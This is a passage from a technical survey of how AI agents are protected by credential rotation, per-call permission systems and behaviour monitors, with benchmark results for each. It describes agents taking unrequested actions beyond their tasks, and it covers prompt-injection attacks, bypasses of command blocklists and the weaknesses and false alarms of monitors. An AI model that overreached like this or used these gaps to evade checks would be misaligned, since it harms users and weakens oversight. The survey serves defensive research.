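A company rarely knows how much money and effort a theft takes or how much the attacker values access. *When to Reset Your Keys* (2016) criticises FlipIt for relying on detailed knowledge of the attacker that is hard to verify in advance. FlipIt is useful for comparing strategies, but not for calculating exactly how often to replace a particular key.

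### Why forced password changes failed

Many organisations used to make employees change their passwords every few months, for much the same reason that companies now rotate tokens. In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter tested whether these changes lock out an attacker who already has the old password. They collected passwords from more than 7,700 accounts and designed a search that starts from a user's old password to find the new one. Their main result, quoted in ITPro's *Expiring passwords fail to lock out hackers*, was that the search could break roughly 41 percent of passwords in under three seconds each. They suggested that abandoning expiry altogether might be appropriate.

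Chiasson and van Oorschot (2015) concluded in *Quantifying the Security Advantage of Password Expiration Policies* that even the best possible benefit of expiry is relatively minor. The arithmetic of guessing helps explain why. Suppose an attacker can try every possible password in a year. If the password never changes, he is certain to find it. If the user picks a new random password every quarter, he has a one-in-four chance of finding it each quarter, and his chance of succeeding within the year is 1 − (3/4)⁴, or 68 percent. Even changing the password after every guess would only reduce this to about 63 percent.

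NIST's *Authentication and Authenticator Management*, which sets rules for logins to US government systems, now forbids mandatory routine password changes. The previous version only advised against them. The rules still require a change when there is evidence of compromise. NIST explains that users tend to alter their old password in predictable ways that attackers can copy, so routine expiry gives a false sense of security. Users may also choose weaker passwords if they expect to replace them soon.

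Most of this argument does not apply to random tokens generated by machines. A thief can't work out a new token from the old one, and software doesn't choose weaker secrets when it has to replace them often. A long random token is also practically impossible to guess, whatever its lifetime, so rotation helps only by cutting off people who have stolen a token. The one-hour limit that Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend for access tokens is therefore consistent with NIST's ban on routine password changes.

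The argument does carry over when a thief who has an old credential can get its replacement. A thief with a usable refresh token can exchange it for a new access token, much as he could guess that "Summer1" has become "Summer2". He can also get each new repository key if an administrator saves it in a file he can read. Making the new credentials random doesn't help in either case, because the thief doesn't need to guess them.

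### Why most alarms are false

Detection reduces a thief's access only if someone responds to the right alarm. Suppose the company's agents perform one million actions a day, of which ten are malicious. A monitor detects 99 percent of malicious actions and has a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent:

| Kind of action | Number per day | Share that raises an alarm | Alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
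| Malicious | 10 | 99% | 9.9 |
| Harmless | 999,990 | 0.1% | About 1,000 |

Fewer than 1 percent of the alarms are real. If an analyst needs five minutes to check each alarm, the company needs ten or eleven full-time analysts to do the 84 hours of checking each day.

When attacks are rare, most alarms from a 99-percent-accurate detector can be false. People often overlook this, an error called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-positive rate, not the detection rate, limits such a system. If ten in a million actions are malicious, a detector that catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest raises about 10,000 false alarms and 9.9 real ones. Catching all ten would hardly change that ratio. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would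 have to fall to about one in 100,000.

The company can reduce false alarms by judging whole tasks instead of single actions. Suppose the million actions belong to 50,000 tasks of 20 actions each, and all ten malicious actions occur in one task. If one suspicious action is enough to flag a task, the monitor still flags about 990 harmless tasks a day. If two are required, it flags only about nine harmless tasks a day and almost certainly still catches the attack.

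But this calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, and the false alarms an agent triggers usually aren't. The harmless request for twelve branches' statements, for example, involves several unusual steps at once. A new version of the model can raise the false-positive rate for every task on the same day. At a rate of 1 percent, the original monitor would produce 10,000 false alarms a day. An attacker who knows the rule can also spread their actions across many tasks.

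*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every alarm or ignoring them all. Waiting for more evidence also increases D in the formula for a thief's access. A monitor that waits for a second suspicious action may respond too late if that action is the email that sends out fifty customers' records.

### How one old key keeps a path open

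An attacker can often use one credential to obtain another. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) describes identity snowball attacks, in which an attacker who has broken into one computer uses the accounts of people logged in there to attack other computers. A graph can represent this spread, with a point for each credential or machine and an arrow from x to y if an attacker who has x can get y.

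Suppose the accounting company has replaced its agents' login secrets with workload identity, and all its access tokens last one hour. The repository key still has no expiry date. The repository contains the code for both agents' host programs, and the nightly build installs the latest version. An attacker then finds a six-month-old backup of the coding agent's machine. The access tokens in it are useless, but the repository key gives him a path to the customer records:

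| What the attacker has | What he can get next | When the step closes |
|---|---|---|
| Old backup | Repository key | When the company replaces the key |
| Repository key | Permission to change the support agent's code | When the company replaces the key |
| Changed code | Foothold on the support agent's server after the next build | When someone finds and removes the change |
| Foothold | Every new token for the records and mailbox | When the company cleans the server |

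The hourly tokens at the end of the path do not protect the records, because the attacker gets newly issued ones. Replacing the repository key with an hourly token would make the old backup useless to the attacker. But someone who stole a live token and needed five minutes to upload malicious code would still succeed 92 percent of the time. The code would remain after the token expired, so the company also needs to review changes before installing them.

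Taipale and Lainio (2026), in *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation*, use a similar graph to compare designs. They give each service a weight for the damage its compromise would cause. A design's score is

Σ p(x) · W(x),

where p(x) is the probability that an attacker compromises x within a set period, and W(x) is the total weight of the services he can reach from there. The following invented figures apply this formula to the company's credentials:

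| Credential | Chance of theft in a year | Weight it reaches | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository key | 5% | 20 (all four services) | 1.00 |
| Records token | 5% | 10 | 0.50 |
| Mailbox token | 5% | 5 | 0.25 |
| Cloud token | 5% | 3 | 0.15 |
| Total | | | 1.90 |

Halving the chance of theft for the three short-lived tokens would reduce the total to 1.45. A reliable review of code changes would instead reduce it to 1.00, by stopping an attacker who has the repository key from getting beyond the repository, which has a weight of 2.

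Such scores depend on the probabilities and weights used as inputs, and Taipale and Lainio do not estimate the probabilities. The sum counts a service twice if an attacker reaches it through two credentials, so it gives an upper limit on the expected damage. In one of their tests, which used synthetic risk figures, dividing services into as many as six groups with separate issuers reduced the average expected damage by up to 36 percent compared with a single group. Separate groups help less if their services all accept tokens from one shared issuer.

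A graph also covers only the steps that someone has drawn. Taipale and Lainio exclude attacks through compromised software and any spread that doesn't use credentials, so their published model would leave out the malicious code change in the example and a planted email that misleads the support agent. Other steps are easy to overlook. For example, if a service sends password-reset links to the support mailbox, anyone who can read the mailbox may be able to take over the associated account.

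*Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that a sub-agent can never reach more than the agent that delegated to it, if permissions and risk budgets only shrink at each step. The proof covers authority passed down the chain, but the coding agent did not get its repository key from the support agent. It can therefore reach the repository no matter how narrowly the support agent delegates the task. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) warns that other programs running beside an agent can often read such keys too, which gives attackers more places to start.

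## Controlled tests of access limits

A graph of permissions shows what an attacker could reach, but not whether access rules stop a misled agent in practice. To test this, researchers give an agent ordinary tasks, attack it while it works, and compare the results with and without the rules. They usually report the share of ordinary tasks that the agent still completes and the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

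### Checking every tool call

Progent blocks any tool call that its current policy does not allow. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the system on two collections of tasks and attacks. In AgentDojo, an agent handles banking, travel, office work and Slack messages, and some of the data it reads contains an attacker's instructions. Agent Security Bench (ASB) has ten kinds of agent and five attack templates.

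A language model wrote the policy for each task from the user's request, and revised it as the agent learned more. In the main tests, both the agent and the policy writer ran on a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. On AgentDojo the researchers also allowed harmless read-only tools in every task. They later tried other models as the agent:

| Benchmark | Agent's model | Attack success without Progent | Attack success with Progent |
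|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo | Meta-SecAlign-70B, trained to resist injection | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| ASB | GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |

According to Shi and colleagues, the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. They give no figure for the added delay, although the policy model has to read each tool result before the agent continues. The choice of model alone also made a large difference. All of these models are now old, so the success rates without Progent are a poor guide to current agents.

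Much of the benefit comes from checking the details of each tool call. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a defence that only chooses which tools to offer the agent. That defence let more attacks through, and the agent completed fewer tasks, because the defence could only allow a tool completely or remove it. Removing the support agent's email tool, for example, would stop it from doing its job.

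Progent normally requires someone to approve any change that expands the policy, but in the main tests every change was approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. If an attacker's text had led the policy model to allow a harmful call, nothing else would have stopped the call. The low success rates in the table therefore depend on GPT-4o rarely proposing such a change, not on the approval step.

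*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) had warned of this weakness in March, noting that planted text might lead Progent to loosen its own restrictions. Shi and colleagues tested attacks aimed at the policy model, including text that told it to allow all tools. These attacks raised the success rate only slightly, even with every change still approved automatically.

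The researchers also tried refusing every expansion. This stopped slightly more attacks than approving every one, but an agent that finds it needs another tool may then be unable to finish its task. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6 percent of policy changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few to check. But the test assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never let an agent send money to just anyone. An employee with a queue of complaints to clear might be less careful.

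The attacks that succeeded on ASB mostly used tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate tools and seemed relevant to the task. Hand-written rules based on extra knowledge of the tools reduced the success rate to zero, but a company facing a new attack may not have that knowledge. An attacker who finds a request that looks like part of the job may also be able to use it repeatedly, so a 1 percent success rate does not mean that each malicious email has a 1 percent chance of succeeding.

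Shi and colleagues also tested Progent on a group of agents, with one coordinator and six specialists for jobs such as banking and travel. Progent stopped more than 95 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The researchers applied a single policy to the whole group because all the agents worked for the same user. The test therefore doesn't show how well separate policies would contain a misled support agent that passes work to a coding agent with different permissions.

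### Perfect scores and new attacks

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes PAuth, which derives permissions for specific operations from the user's request. PAuth reportedly allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call, both on AgentDojo and in a deployment of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Surapani and colleagues caution that a request can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt could lead PAuth to grant more permissions than the user intended.

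*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) cites a similar result for the Open Agent Passport, which checks tool calls before they run. Under a strict policy, it reduced attackers' success rate from 74.6 percent to zero. Its developers assume that the attacker cannot compromise the checking software itself.

A score of zero means that the policy stopped every attack in the test, but it is weaker evidence that the policy would stop an attacker who can study it and look for gaps. Rashidi describes a project called ShellSieve that looked for gaps in the lists of forbidden commands that developers write to stop coding agents from doing damage. A language model proposed ways around 1,709 lists from GitHub, and the researchers ran the proposals in an isolated environment to see whether they worked. Depending on the type of bypass, between 69.0 and 98.6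 percent of the lists were vulnerable.

By default, Progent blocks whatever the policy does not mention, which is safer than a list of forbidden commands that permits whatever its author forgot. Both still depend on whoever writes the rules. Every enforcement method in Rashidi's survey of 39 papers assumes an honest policy author, and none deals with mistakes in writing the policy.

Good results for these systems also don't carry over to agents that make no such checks. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three frameworks for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, all three control which tools an agent can use, but they don't authorize each call based on its actual details. A company that builds its support agent with one of them would have to add that check.

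### Fitting permissions to the task

In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) measured whether their software could choose a smaller set of permissions for a task than a language model would, but they ran no attacks.

The choice is difficult because permissions overlap. In Google Calendar, for example, more than one OAuth scope covers 24 of the 37 available operations. MiniScope takes the agent's plan and finds the scopes that cover every call in it at the lowest total cost,

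Σ cost(v) · x(v),

where x(v) is 1 if MiniScope grants scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(v) depends on how many operations v permits. It then asks the user to approve any scope that the agent does not already have.

The researchers had a language model write requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox, then asked five models to choose the permissions for each request. The commercial models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, found the smallest sufficient set in 70 to 83 percent of cases, and two open models did so in 20 to 34 percent. When a request involved several services, GPT-5's choices allowed an average of 12 percent more operations than MiniScope's, and the open model Qwen 3's choices allowed more than twice as many.

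MiniScope's own cost formula defined the correct answer in this comparison, so no other method could score better. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether there is only one best set of permissions. Counting operations gives deleting a message the same weight as listing folders, so the smallest set may not be the safest. Zhu and colleagues say developers can substitute another cost formula.

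The same method showed that six of the nine connections Zhu and colleagues list between ChatGPT or Claude and outside services requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connection requested permissions for 50 operations when 32 would have been enough, so it could change and delete mail even though ChatGPT's interface offered only reading. These findings date from December 2025, and the companies may have changed the permissions since.

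MiniScope added little delay, increasing the time for a request involving several services from 4.91 to 5.23 seconds. Having GPT-5 choose the permissions increased it to 20.5 seconds and cost about six cents more per request. These times exclude the wait for the user's decision. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to approve between 18 and 60 percent of requests, depending on how cautious they were. Because the users were also simulated, the experiment could not show whether real people would read the approval requests.

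MiniScope would stop a planted email from making an agent delete messages if the agent only has permission to read and the user refuses its request for more. It would not stop the support agent from sending fifty records to a stranger, because that agent already has permission to read the records and send mail. Zhu and colleagues say that MiniScope offers no guarantee against attacks that stay within existing permissions. Progent can restrict the recipient, but a person or a model has to write that rule.

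*SkillScope* (2026) compared behaviour before and after adding limits. It examined skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent, and restricted actions that went beyond the user's task. The restrictions reduced such actions by 88.56 percent, reportedly without preventing legitimate tasks.

### Permissions for a chain of agents

*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) describes a system for delegation between agents. The system predicts the necessary permissions from the wording of the request, before any agent starts work, and puts them in a macaroon, which the agents can narrow as they delegate. The evaluation includes no attacks, and the design assumes that the agents' code is not malicious.

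In tests of its prediction step on synthetic requests, CAPMAS could grant up to ten permissions per request. It granted every necessary permission for 90.9 percent of requests in a set with 1,217 tools to choose from, and for 92.3 percent in a set with 3,176. The remaining requests would fail because the agent would lack a permission it needed. On the set with 1,217 tools, a language model that chose the permissions itself granted every necessary permission for only 37.4 percent of requests.

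Veski and colleagues also varied the limit on the smaller set. No request there needed more than three permissions:

| Most permissions allowed per request | Requests that received everything they needed | Share of granted permissions that were unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.7% | 40.2% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 75.6% |
| 20 | 93.9% | 86.9% |
| 60 | 96.9% | 95.4% |

With a limit of ten permissions, about one request in eleven fails, yet three-quarters of the permissions granted are unnecessary. Ten is still far fewer than an agent would have with all of the user's access. But which permissions the agent receives matters more than how many. If one of the support agent's unnecessary permissions let it export the whole customer database, the other limits would hardly matter. CAPMAS relies on agents to narrow their tokens further as they delegate, and the permission test did not measure how well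 they do this.

Veski and colleagues also report that delegation is 30 times faster with CAPMAS than with OAuth token exchange, taking 0.01 milliseconds to add a restriction instead of 0.30. However, a complete request in their working prototype took 10.8 seconds on average, about 10 of which were spent running the language model. CAPMAS saves more time by avoiding trips to the token issuer than through the faster calculation. In simulated chains of up to 25 agents, with 20 milliseconds per network trip, it roughly halved the delay from delegation.

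### Secrets that an agent can read

*SUDP* (2026) tests the speed of a credential broker and relies on a mathematical proof for its security. The proof shows that the broker will carry out only operations the user has approved, within the approved time and number of uses. The proof assumes that the user's screen describes each operation completely and accurately, and the broker does not protect secrets from an attacker who controls it while it is using them.

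A call through the broker took 1.21 milliseconds, compared with 0.45 for a direct call, so the added computing time is a weak argument against brokers. These figures exclude network delays and the time a person takes to approve a request, because all the software ran on one machine and a program stood in for the user's security key. The larger burden is on the user's attention, which the user can reduce by approving repeated use for low-risk operations such as reading an inbox.

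Without a broker, anything a coding agent opens may be able to reach secrets. Rashidi describes a flaw in Claude Code, since patched, that let a malicious repository extract data, including API keys, before the user had confirmed that they trusted it. With SUDP or MiniScope, the agent holds no service credential to reveal.

Restricting only one tool doesn't give the same protection. If the accounting company stopped the coding agent's command tool from opening the key file, another tool for reading files might still open it. Similarly, when a company runs Progent as a separate program between an agent and its outside tools, Progent cannot check tools built into the agent.

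### Tasks without attackers, and tokens without expiry

Most of these evaluations concern attacks, but agents also exceed their tasks when there is no attacker. Rashidi cites a study in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1 percent under realistic instructions. None of the access-control papers in Rashidi's survey addresses this kind of overreach. A policy could block every planted instruction in a test and still let the coding agent delete another team's database.

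Researchers also leave out cases that are difficult to score. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* reports that reviewers for ToolPrivBench, which tests whether agents choose tools with more access than necessary, discarded scenarios in which the difference in access was ambiguous. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer an agent towards a different, legitimate hotel. They considered these attacks unrealistic because someone who controls the hotel information could simply falsify it. But falsified information also threatens real agents, and a rule that allows hotel bookings would not block the resulting booking.

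Zhou and Zhang want tests to examine which unauthorized effects remain possible, as well as what the agent did. If none of the attacks in a test tries to export the customer database, a policy that permits the export gets the same score as one that forbids it. Surapani and colleagues would also measure how often a defence blocks legitimate actions and how much work it gives users. Rashidi finds that researchers almost never test isolation and access-control designs against each other on a shared benchmark, so results for different systems are hard to compare.

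The evaluations of Progent, MiniScope, CAPMAS and SUDP did not vary token lifetimes. MiniScope discards temporary permissions at the end of a session, and SUDP lets the user set an expiry time, but neither evaluation measured how much protection this adds. Varying the lifetime would have made little difference in tests like these, because the agent uses its token before it expires. The average CAPMAS request took 10.8 seconds, much less than even a five-minute token lifetime.

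Researchers testing rotation would need to include a delay. They could copy a token during one task and try to use it ten minutes or a day later, or check whether an agent can still use a permission after finishing the work that required it. *CreepScope* (2026) treats whether an agent keeps such a permission as a separate question from whether each call is authorized. PORTICO, another system in Rashidi's survey, withdraws an agent's time-limited tokens as soon as each part of a task ends. To measure the benefit, researchers would also have to include services that check tokens offline.

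## Controlled tests of behaviour monitoring

Access rules can't stop an agent from causing harm through actions they allow, so a company also needs a monitor to detect that harm. Researchers test monitors on records of normal and abnormal runs. They measure the share of abnormal runs a monitor catches and the share of normal runs it wrongly flags, called the false-positive rate.

Many researchers instead report a single score called AUC, which is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless case. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUC is useful for ranking detectors, but a company can't predict from AUC alone how many false alarms to expect, because that depends on the threshold the company sets.

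### Learning one agent's routine

*TraceAegis* needs only a gateway's log of the calls between an agent and its tools, including their order, inputs and outputs. From normal runs, the system works out which tools follow which and splits each run into short units. A language model then summarises the conditions for each unit, for example that knee pain or arm pain leads to an orthopaedics referral. The system flags any new run that contains an unfamiliar unit or one whose conditions don't hold.

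The researchers tested it on two agents, one that refers patients to hospital departments and one that files purchase requests. For each agent they generated 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs followed an unfamiliar sequence, and the rest followed a familiar sequence with something wrong in the details.

With DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis caught 96.3 percent of the clinic agent's abnormal runs. The reported precision, recall and accuracy imply that it also flagged about 3 percent of the normal ones. With a smaller model, Gemma 3, it caught 93.3 percent but flagged about 36 percent of normal runs. When TraceAegis did not split runs into units, its accuracy with DeepSeek-V3 fell from 96.5 to 70.8 percent, because the rules for different departments were mixed together.

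The researchers also tested TraceAegis at a technology company, where an internal team attacked an agent that looks for vulnerabilities in code. In one attack, text hidden in a configuration file made the agent write its report before running the code. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 planted anomalies of this general kind. That figure doesn't measure how often the system would flag the company's ordinary work.

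Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, use past runs to judge each action before it happens. Their system records whether each value in a tool call came from the user, from a trusted source or from text that outsiders can write. It then makes up to three checks:

1. A classifier trained on earlier runs allows the call, blocks it or marks it as doubtful.
2. A doubtful call can go ahead if its sensitive values are already on an approved list and came from trusted sources.
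3. A language model compares any remaining call with the user's request.

Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3 percent of successful injections and about 5 percent of harmless runs on AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn. It did slightly better on the researchers' own collection, which had about 30 times as many user requests.

The design assumes that the user is trustworthy and that the request shows what the agent should do. The accounting company's support agent takes its requests from strangers' emails, so the third check would have much less usable information.

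### Which parts of the log reveal an attack

In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained detectors on sessions labelled as harmless or attacked. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, contains 80 tasks involving calendars, files, databases and similar tools. The attacked sessions contain tool calls with altered arguments, altered responses or both.

Detectors that were given only the tools' names, the length of each response and a fingerprint of the arguments reached an AUC of 0.64. When Zavrak instead used numerical summaries of what the arguments and responses meant, the AUC rose to 0.917. The attacks changed the content of the calls but had little effect on the choice of tools. A company that keeps content out of its logs for privacy would therefore lose most of the evidence these detectors use.

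Testing a detector on the same tasks it was trained on can also make it look much better than it is. A detector without access to content scored 0.898 on tasks it had seen in training but only 0.640 on new ones, because it had learned which tools belonged to which task rather than how to recognise attacks. The score of the equivalent detector with access to content fell from 0.992 to 0.891.

XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, performed best on new tasks. It caught 92.7 percent of attacked sessions and flagged 7.1 percent of harmless ones. GraphSAGE, a neural network that treats each session as a graph of linked calls, caught 76.9 percent and flagged 10.7 percent. Graph methods offered little advantage here, although Zavrak suggests they may help where the links between calls carry more information.

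A third method, random forest, had the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, but it flagged 19.1 percent of harmless sessions. False alarms barely affect that score because RAS-Eval contains more than six attacked sessions for every harmless one. They would matter far more in a real company, where attacks are rare.

Small changes were hard to detect. In one test, GraphSAGE caught 87 percent of attacks that altered both arguments and responses, but only 37 percent of those that altered arguments alone. An example of the latter would be a planted email that makes the support agent look up one customer instead of another.

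The dataset may also be flawed, because the harmless sessions came from eight language models but all the attacked ones came from one, GLM-4-Flash. Zavrak acknowledges that a detector with access to content might partly have learned to recognise that model's style.

### Language models as auditors

*TraceAegis* and Zavrak's detectors need examples to learn from. A language model can instead read an agent's actions and judge whether they are safe. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tests this on OpenAgentSafety, a collection of safe and unsafe agent runs. A model that audited every action caught 81.5 percent of unsafe runs and flagged 11.8 percent of safe ones.

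To reduce the cost, the researchers added a gate, a set of rules that chooses which actions the model reads. After tuning, the gate cut the text processed by 69 percent. The false-positive rate fell to 5.9 percent, but the system caught only 72.8 percent of unsafe runs. The gate wrongly skipped actions including an upgrade of third-party code, a command missing from its keyword list and two clicks in a browser. Coding agents routinely take actions like these, so it would be difficult to write a gate that selects only the dangerous ones.

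*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to groups of agents. Its monitor draws a graph of the permitted connections between agents and tools, then adds each message and tool call as it happens. A language model compares this activity with written security policies and can raise an alert or intervene.

He and colleagues tested the monitor on an email assistant and on Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose group of agents. It detected unauthorised tool use and agents working together against the user's interests. These two case studies show what the monitor can catch but not how reliably, and the researchers leave larger tests to future work. The design assumes that nobody has compromised the monitor.

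### Finding a compromised agent in a group

*G-Safeguard* (2025) treats a group of agents as a graph of who sends messages to whom. It trains a detector on agents labelled as normal or malicious, then cuts the connections of any agent the detector classifies as malicious. In the paper's tests, a trained detector could be used on a larger group without retraining.

*BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that trains only on normal messages, because labelled attacks are hard to obtain. It turns each agent's message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and combines this with averages for the agent's neighbours and for the whole group. During training, it adds random noise to some normal messages to create artificial anomalies. In use, it gives the highest anomaly scores to the agents that differ most from the rest.

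Miao and colleagues simulated groups in which an attacker controlled three agents through planted prompts, false memories or manipulated tools. BlindGuard's AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.94, depending on the attack and how the agents were connected. G-Safeguard scored between 0.94 and 1.00 when it had been trained on the same kind of attack it was tested on. When the researchers trained it on planted prompts and tested it on false memories, it scored 0.60 to 0.64, while BlindGuard scored 0.73 to 0.79.

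Cutting off suspicious agents also limited the damage. In chains where each agent passed messages to the next, BlindGuard reduced the success rate of tool attacks after three rounds from 48 to 16 percent.

However, BlindGuard always flagged the three agents with the highest scores, and there were three attackers. On a group with no attackers, the same method would cut off three harmless agents. A company would need to use a score threshold instead, and the AUC doesn't show how many false alarms that would cause.

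Tests by other researchers were less favourable. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) tested BlindGuard on agents that recommend products and found that it reduced the spread of false information only moderately in most settings. In *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026), BlindGuard scored between 0.66 and 0.84 against attacks written in the style of normal queries. The same paper proposes a newer detector that reads the model's internal activity. This detector would suit a company that runs its own model, but providers of commercial models don't normally give customers access to that activity.

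The broadest comparison, *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026), tested how well 25 detectors caught agents' mistakes rather than attacks. Groups of agents, running on five models that included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, worked on puzzles arranged like an escape room. The researchers generated the puzzles, so they knew the right answer at every step and could label errors automatically. They ran the detectors on 17,180 actions, about a fifth of which were wrong.

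With full labels, XGBoost again had the highest AUC, at 0.88, and G-Safeguard scored 0.83. The detectors trained without labelled errors, including BlindGuard, all scored 0.70 or lower. The best of these was DOMINANT, a general graph method that had mostly done worse than BlindGuard in BlindGuard's own tests. A detector built to find malicious agents may therefore be of little use against an agent that makes a bad decision. Errors in long-range planning were the hardest to detect, with an average AUC of 0.51 across the methods.

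### Comparing the results

The tests that report both a detection rate and a false-positive rate, or enough figures to calculate one, allow a rough comparison:

| Detector and test data | Share of attacks or abnormal runs caught | Share of harmless runs flagged | When it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TraceAegis* with DeepSeek-V3, clinic agent | 96.3% | About 3% (calculated) | After the run |
| *TraceAegis* with DeepSeek-V3, purchasing agent | 93.3% | About 7% (calculated) | After the run |
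| Agent-Sentry, AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 94.3% | About 5% | Before each action |
| Zavrak's XGBoost detector, new tasks in RAS-Eval | 92.7% | 7.1% | After the session |
| The same method trained and tested on ATBench | 64.3% | 27.4% | After the session |
| Language model auditing every action, OpenAgentSafety | 81.5% | 11.8% | From recorded actions |
| The same auditor with a tuned gate | 72.8% | 5.9% | From recorded actions |

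The figures measure similar things on very different data, so they don't show which detector is best. The two results for XGBoost show how much the data matters. ATBench sessions typically contain only two or three tool calls, and the attacks in them are subtler. TraceAegis's task was easier in one respect, because it monitored the same agent whose routine it had learned.

This table leaves out G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and MAADBench because their results are AUC scores, and SentinelAgent because its case studies produced no rates to compare.

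### How many alarms this would mean

Suppose the support agent handles 1,000 complaints a day, one of which is malicious, and Zavrak's XGBoost detector performs as it did on new tasks in RAS-Eval. It would usually catch the attack, but it would also flag 7.1 percent of the other 999 complaints:

999 × 0.071 ≈ 71 false alarms a day.

Only about one alarm in 78 would be real. If each alarm took five minutes to check, an analyst would spend six hours a day on them. The false-positive rate also varied between Zavrak's three training runs, and one standard deviation either way gives roughly 40 to 100 false alarms a day. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09 percent.

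Other published false-positive rates are higher. Zavrak cites a detector that flagged 66.7 percent of harmless data, and *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites monitors that caught most attacks but flagged 29.3 percent of harmless runs.

A detector's low false-positive rate on one kind of text may not carry over to another. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) examines detectors that scan text for planted instructions. One, ProtectAI v2, flagged only 1.2 percent of ordinary emails but 30.1 percent of the harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo. Because a task involves several outputs, it would have stopped 69.1 percent of the tasks. Another detector flagged none of the same outputs, so the problem is avoidable, but a company would need to test a detector on its own agents' data to know whether it has this problem.

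In simulations, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) found that behavioural detectors raised far too many alarms when used alone. They became much more precise when the system combined their weak signals, giving rare ones more weight and adding them up for each user or program over time.

Fixed rules also remain useful. The experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) considered anomaly detection the most practical way to find threats nobody has seen before, but noted that hand-written descriptions of known attacks have generally worked better in ordinary cybersecurity.

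### How closely the tests resemble real use

Researchers staged almost all of these attacks. The exercise at the technology company came closest to real use, but its attackers were insiders planting known anomalies. Nobody planted the errors in MAADBench, but they were wrong answers to puzzles, not misuse of a company's systems. Miao and colleagues accept that simulation is a limitation and call for tests in more varied settings. Zavrak tried to reduce the problem by combining several datasets, and plans to use logs of real attacks when they become available. An attacker who knows how a monitor works may also adapt to it.

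The normal runs were mostly artificial too, drawn from benchmarks and generated tasks rather than months of customers' requests. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), current software for running agents doesn't maintain the cross-session baselines that long-term monitoring requires. *CatchBench* (2026) says that tests of graph detectors have concentrated on malicious agents rather than harmless failures caused by outdated or changing information. These tests therefore give little indication of how many false alarms a new product or model update would cause.

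Sequeira and colleagues reply that deployed agents usually have specific jobs, so their past runs show recurring patterns. This argument is stronger for the support agent than for the coding agent, whose work varies far more.

The detectors also worked from tidier logs than most companies have. Each received a usable record of the activity it had to check, whereas the accounting company would first have to join the logs of several services. Agent-Sentry relies partly on the agent to report where each value came from. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that these reports aren't fully trustworthy by themselves, which is a serious concern if an attacker has misled the agent. *TraceAegis* avoids the problem by using the gateway's log, on the grounds that companies often can't see an agent's instructions or reasoning. But a gateway doesn't record anything that bypasses it, such as a script that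 the coding agent runs on its own machine.

Timing is the other major difference between the detectors. Of those in the table, only Agent-Sentry decides before the agent acts. Zavrak considers a detector that waits for the session to end suitable for audits and investigations, but says real-time use would require a way to decide on partial evidence. Miao and colleagues describe BlindGuard as an addition to preventive measures. It can't stop a compromised agent's first message, but it can cut the agent off before the next round.

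Even a monitor that checks every step may react late. Ma and colleagues studied chains of errors in which one agent's mistake leads to others. Detection rates were up to 12 percentage points higher for errors in the middle of a chain than for similar errors overall. Detectors were slightly worse than usual at catching the first error, when stopping the agent would have prevented the rest.

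## Measurements and surveys of deployed systems

Controlled tests measure how well a defence can work, but not how many organisations use it. The evidence on use comes from surveys and from scans of public code and internet servers. Scans are good at finding exposed credentials but reveal much less about access rules and monitoring, which outsiders rarely see. Most of the evidence on those comes from companies' reports about themselves.

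### Secrets in public code

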